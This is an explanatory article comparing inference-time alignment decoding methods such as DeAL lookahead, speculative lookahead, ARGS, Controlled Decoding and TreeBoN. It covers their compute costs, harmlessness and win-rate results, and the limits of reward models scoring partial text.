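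A program can extend all ten candidates in parallel, which saves time but not computation. It must still generate the 32 tokens of each continuation one at a time, since each token depends on those before it, so the 20-token sentence takes up to 640 sequential steps. With enough hardware, best-of-320 could generate all its samples in parallel and finish in about 20 steps.

On the keyword task, a simple check would avoid much of this work. The heuristic is at most 1, and the first candidate always has the highest log probability. If its continuation contains every keyword, no other candidate can score higher, so the program needn't extend the other nine. Falcon included all the keywords in 62% of its sentences with the prompt alone. Assuming greedy decoding, a program could first generate a sentence without lookahead and search only if a keyword is missing. A learned reward has no fixed maximum,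 so a similar shortcut would need a threshold for a good enough score.

### Letting a small model write the lookahead

Nishanth Nakshatri and colleagues developed a version of this shortcut in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*. They first measured a full lookahead search like DeAL's and found that it was 8.62 to 15.35 times as computationally demanding as greedy decoding.

Those figures count calls to the language model rather than seconds. The search considered three candidates and looked ahead three tokens for keywords and five for harmlessness, so k × l was 9 and 15 respectively. The measured figures are so close to these products that each parallel candidate must have counted as a separate call. By the same count, DeAL's keyword settings would require up to about 320 times as many calls as greedy decoding.

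Three tokens of lookahead were enough to raise hard coverage on CommonGen from 60.8% to 93.1% for OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. The reward in this test gave partial credit, so the search could collect keywords one at a time as they appeared in the lookahead. DeAL's all-or-nothing test required the whole sentence. The two results come from different models and prompts, but they suggest that a better heuristic could have replaced much of DeAL's compute-heavy lookahead on this task. As with DeAL, the sentences could be unnatural. Given "cook", "top", "pan", "stove" and "vegetable", the full search produced "I cooked a top pan of vegetables on the stove".

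To reduce the cost further, Nakshatri and colleagues adapted speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. This is faster because a model can read several tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Their method works as follows:

1. The small model drafts three or five tokens.
2. The large model finds the first drafted token that differs from its own top choice, and the program discards the draft from there on.
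3. The reward function scores what remains.
4. If the large model accepted enough of the draft and the reward is high enough, the program keeps all the accepted tokens at once.
5. If the reward is too low, the program falls back on a search over the large model's top three tokens, with the small model writing the continuations. If the large model rejected too much of the draft, it may first get a chance to write a token or two itself.

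Huang and colleagues had already suggested using a model that needs less compute for the lookahead. Nakshatri and colleagues also tested that simpler idea, running the fallback search at every token. The table gives their harmlessness results with the smallest draft model in each family, along with compute relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | OPT-13B, harmless | Cost | Qwen1.5-7B, harmless | Cost |
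|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 80.30% | 1 | 91.75% | 1 |
| Full lookahead | 91.75% | 14.7 | 97.15% | 15.4 |
| Small model writes every lookahead | 89.65% | 2.1 | 97.30% | 6.4 |
| Speculative lookahead | 87.85% | 1.2 | 95.55% | 2.9 |

For OPT-13B, the speculative method was 12.15 times faster than full lookahead and cost only about a fifth more than greedy decoding. Each output token took an average of 0.56 calls to the large model and 8.51 to the small one, and a small call cost 0.077 as much as a large one:

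0.56 + 8.51 × 0.077 ≈ 1.2

The saving was smaller for Qwen because the difference in compute between its draft and main models was smaller. The paper's abstract reports speedups of 2.2 to 12.15 times over full lookahead, but the 2.2 matches the simpler method in the third row, with a larger Qwen draft model. The speculative method's smallest speedup was 2.96 times.

These tests used 2,000 conversations from HH-RLHF, so the standard error of each percentage is below one point. They provide much stronger evidence that lookahead with a learned reward reduces harmful output than DeAL's own small human evaluation does. Full lookahead reduced the number of harmful answers by 58% for OPT and 65% for Qwen. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers, and it agreed well with human labels on 200 answers (an F1 score of 94%). Three crowdworkers agreed unanimously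 on only 46% of those answers, and one of the paper's authors then relabelled 134 of the 200, so the human labels were not entirely independent.

The draft model has to share the main model's vocabulary, so in practice both must come from one model family. Nakshatri and colleagues also left out batching, in which a server handles many users' requests together, so we can't tell from their speedups how much a busy commercial service would save.

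### What other methods score, and when

Another way to reduce the computation is to score unfinished text directly. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD, 2023) and ARGS (2024) do this at every token. ARGS adds a weighted reward to the language model's score for each candidate, much as DeAL does, but without generating a continuation first. With ten candidates, a seven-billion-parameter language model and a reward model as small as DeAL's, the scoring would add only about 18% to the computation if the program reuses the reward model's computations for earlier tokens.

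Controlled Decoding, also from 2023, trains a separate scorer to predict the finished answer's reward from a partial answer. The scorer can compare single tokens or blocks of several. It has to be trained in advance, but the system then doesn't have to generate continuations and discard them.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combines best-of-n with a tree search. It samples 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length, and keeps the best 32. It then samples four continuations of each, for 128 again, and repeats the selection and sampling until the answers are complete. A reward model then picks the final answer. The method generates the same total number of tokens as best-of-128.

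| Method | Text scored | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished answers | Reward model |
| DeAL | Text so far, a candidate token and its continuation | Rule or reward model |
| RAD and ARGS | Text so far and a candidate token | Reward model |
| Controlled Decoding | Text so far and a candidate token or block | Model trained to predict the final reward |
| TreeBoN | Text so far and a sampled segment | Comparison of two language models, then a reward model |

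### Reward models on unfinished text

Developers usually train reward models on complete answers, so the models' scores for incomplete ones can be erratic. Qiu and colleagues tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence through an explanation of variance. The score fell by 6.13 points at the lead-in to the formula, rose by 0.56 at the formula itself, and rose by another 4.12 when the answer began to define the symbols. A search that scored the text at the lead-in might have discarded a good explanation just before the formula. With 32 tokens of lookahead, the score would also have covered the formula and perhaps the first definition.

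They also scored answers one third of the way through and again when finished, and found almost no correlation between the two scores. Cutting the text at a natural break in meaning hardly helped. The test shows that partial scores can be useless, but all the answers came from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Lookahead solves this problem for short answers. If a sentence has 20 tokens, a 32-token continuation reaches the end, so the reward model scores the kind of text it was trained on. In a 192-token answer, the first candidate and its continuation cover only 17% of the final length, which is less than the third that Qiu and colleagues found uninformative. The lookahead reaches the end only when about 32 tokens remain, and by then the search has already chosen most of the answer.

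Harmlessness may be easier to judge early than helpfulness, since whether an explanation is useful often depends on what comes much later. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first few tokens can reveal how safe the whole response is, as one would expect when a reply opens with a refusal. This could explain why Nakshatri and colleagues got large improvements from a five-token lookahead. It also fits DeAL's results, which were convincing on openly malicious questions but gave no clear evidence of a gain in helpfulness over the safety prompt.

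### Replacing lookahead with a trained scorer

TreeBoN scores partial answers with the help of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the trained model gives a token a higher probability than the original model did, the training favoured that token. The score of a partial answer with K tokens is

r = Σ (1/k) × log [P_trained(y_k) / P_original(y_k)], summed over k = 1 to K

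where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token that is three times as probable after training adds log 3, about 1.1, in first position but only 0.11 in tenth. The weight 1/k therefore makes the opening count most.

There is a close mathematical link to DeAL. If β is the weight of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible solution has a known form:

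log P_RLHF(y) = log P_original(y) + r(y)/β − constant

For a finished answer y, the first two terms are DeAL's score with λ = 1/β, so a perfectly trained model would rank finished answers in the same order as DeAL's formula. Its next-token probabilities would also account for every possible continuation, while DeAL generates only one greedy continuation per candidate. DPO aims at the same solution, so comparing the two models estimates the quantity that lookahead is meant to estimate. In practice, training only approximates this solution, and a new objective would require training again, which DeAL was designed to avoid.

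Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare TreeBoN's answers with those of ordinary best-of-128 at equal computation. They used 100 prompts from each of four datasets and averaged three runs. With the better of two DPO-trained models, TreeBoN won 60% to 65% of comparisons when answers could have up to 384 tokens, and 55% to 58% with up to 768. With the other model, it won 54% to 64% with up to 384 tokens and had no lead with up to 768.

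They also measured the effects of the tree and the scorer separately. These are the win rates against ordinary best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using the second DPO model. The standard errors are just under three points.

| Method | Up to 192 tokens | Up to 384 tokens | Up to 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with an ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
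| Best-of-n with the unweighted DPO score | 64.9% | 51.3% | 39.3% |
| TreeBoN | 63.6% | 62.2% | 51.3% |

With an ordinary reward model, tree search did no better than best-of-n. At 192 tokens, changing the scorer produced the full improvement without tree search. Combining tree search with the new scorer had a clear advantage only at the middle length.

The short limit may also have put ordinary best-of-n at a disadvantage by cutting answers off. On grade-school maths problems, a version of best-of-128 solved 44% with a limit of 192 tokens and 97% with 384, so the shorter limit must have cut off many answers. If the same happened on AlpacaFarm, the reward model was scoring incomplete answers even in the final selection.

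### Best-of-n with the same budget

Two other methods in the comparison, speculative rejection and Cascade Reward Sampling, also use ordinary reward models to drop weak answers early. They generated about as many tokens as best-of-16 and won between 49% and 51% of comparisons against it. So three searches that scored partial text with ordinary reward models all performed about as well as generating complete answers and choosing one. None of them uses DeAL's lookahead, so DeAL could do better, but it would have to improve on best-of-n by enough to justify its longer delay.

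Rough arithmetic suggests this would be difficult on DeAL's own length task. Ten samples from MPT would fall well short of DeAL's 53%, but they would also use far less compute than its search. If each sample had an independent 3% chance of being acceptable, MPT would write at least one acceptable summary for 91% of articles with 80 samples, which is half of DeAL's maximum budget. Real samples aren't independent, though, and if the model never wrote a short enough summary for half of the articles, no number of samples would raise the success rate above 50%.

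Malicious questions could need even fewer samples. Unaided, MPT gives harmless answers to 43% of HarmfulQ questions, and at that rate eight independent samples would include at least one harmless answer 99% of the time. The result would then depend mostly on whether the reward model scored a harmless answer highest.

Later research has mostly moved towards larger units of text or trained scorers. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the number of candidates from one block of text to the next while keeping the total computation fixed, so the search can spend more of it on some parts of an answer. *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DARWIN, which beat best-of-n and ARGS on two standard chat benchmarks and performed about as well as models trained on preferences. The paper presents this as a trade of more computation for better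 answers, which is a weaker claim than better answers for the same computation. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* needs no special training beyond ordinary DPO and reports consistent gains over strong baselines across model sizes. For a developer who already has a DPO-trained model, methods of this kind are a more natural starting point than DeAL. DeAL keeps its advantage when the objective is new or changes often, especially if code can check it.

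### Optimising a flawed reward

A more thorough search finds higher-scoring text, but that text is not always better. In TreeBoN's experiments, choosing the best of 128 answers by the unweighted DPO score won only 39.3% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n (768-token column of the table above). Qiu and colleagues warn that such scores are comparable only between responses of the same length, and finished answers vary in length.

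More samples also seem to have helped ordinary best-of-n very little. With answers of up to 384 tokens, TreeBoN with eight openings won 56.4% of comparisons against best-of-8 and 54.5% against best-of-128. Giving best-of-n sixteen times as many samples lowered TreeBoN's win rate by only about two points, which is within the margin of error. The gain might have been small because of over-optimisation, or because the reward model could not distinguish between the best answers.

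DeAL optimises its reward at every token, so a 20-token answer with ten candidates per token requires 200 scores. Its log-probability term limits over-optimisation of the reward, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but a large λ, the weight on the reward, makes the term less effective. Nakshatri and colleagues selected by reward alone. They steered the search with one model and judged the results with another, so the measured fall in harmful answers does not just reflect the steering model's own scores.

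They did not measure helpfulness on those conversations, though, and searching for harmless text can produce useless replies. In one example, a user asked where to dump toxic waste and listed old electronics, medical equipment, drugs and dead bodies. Greedy decoding on Bloomz-7.1B produced "Yes, that's right," and speculative lookahead produced "No, I'm not."
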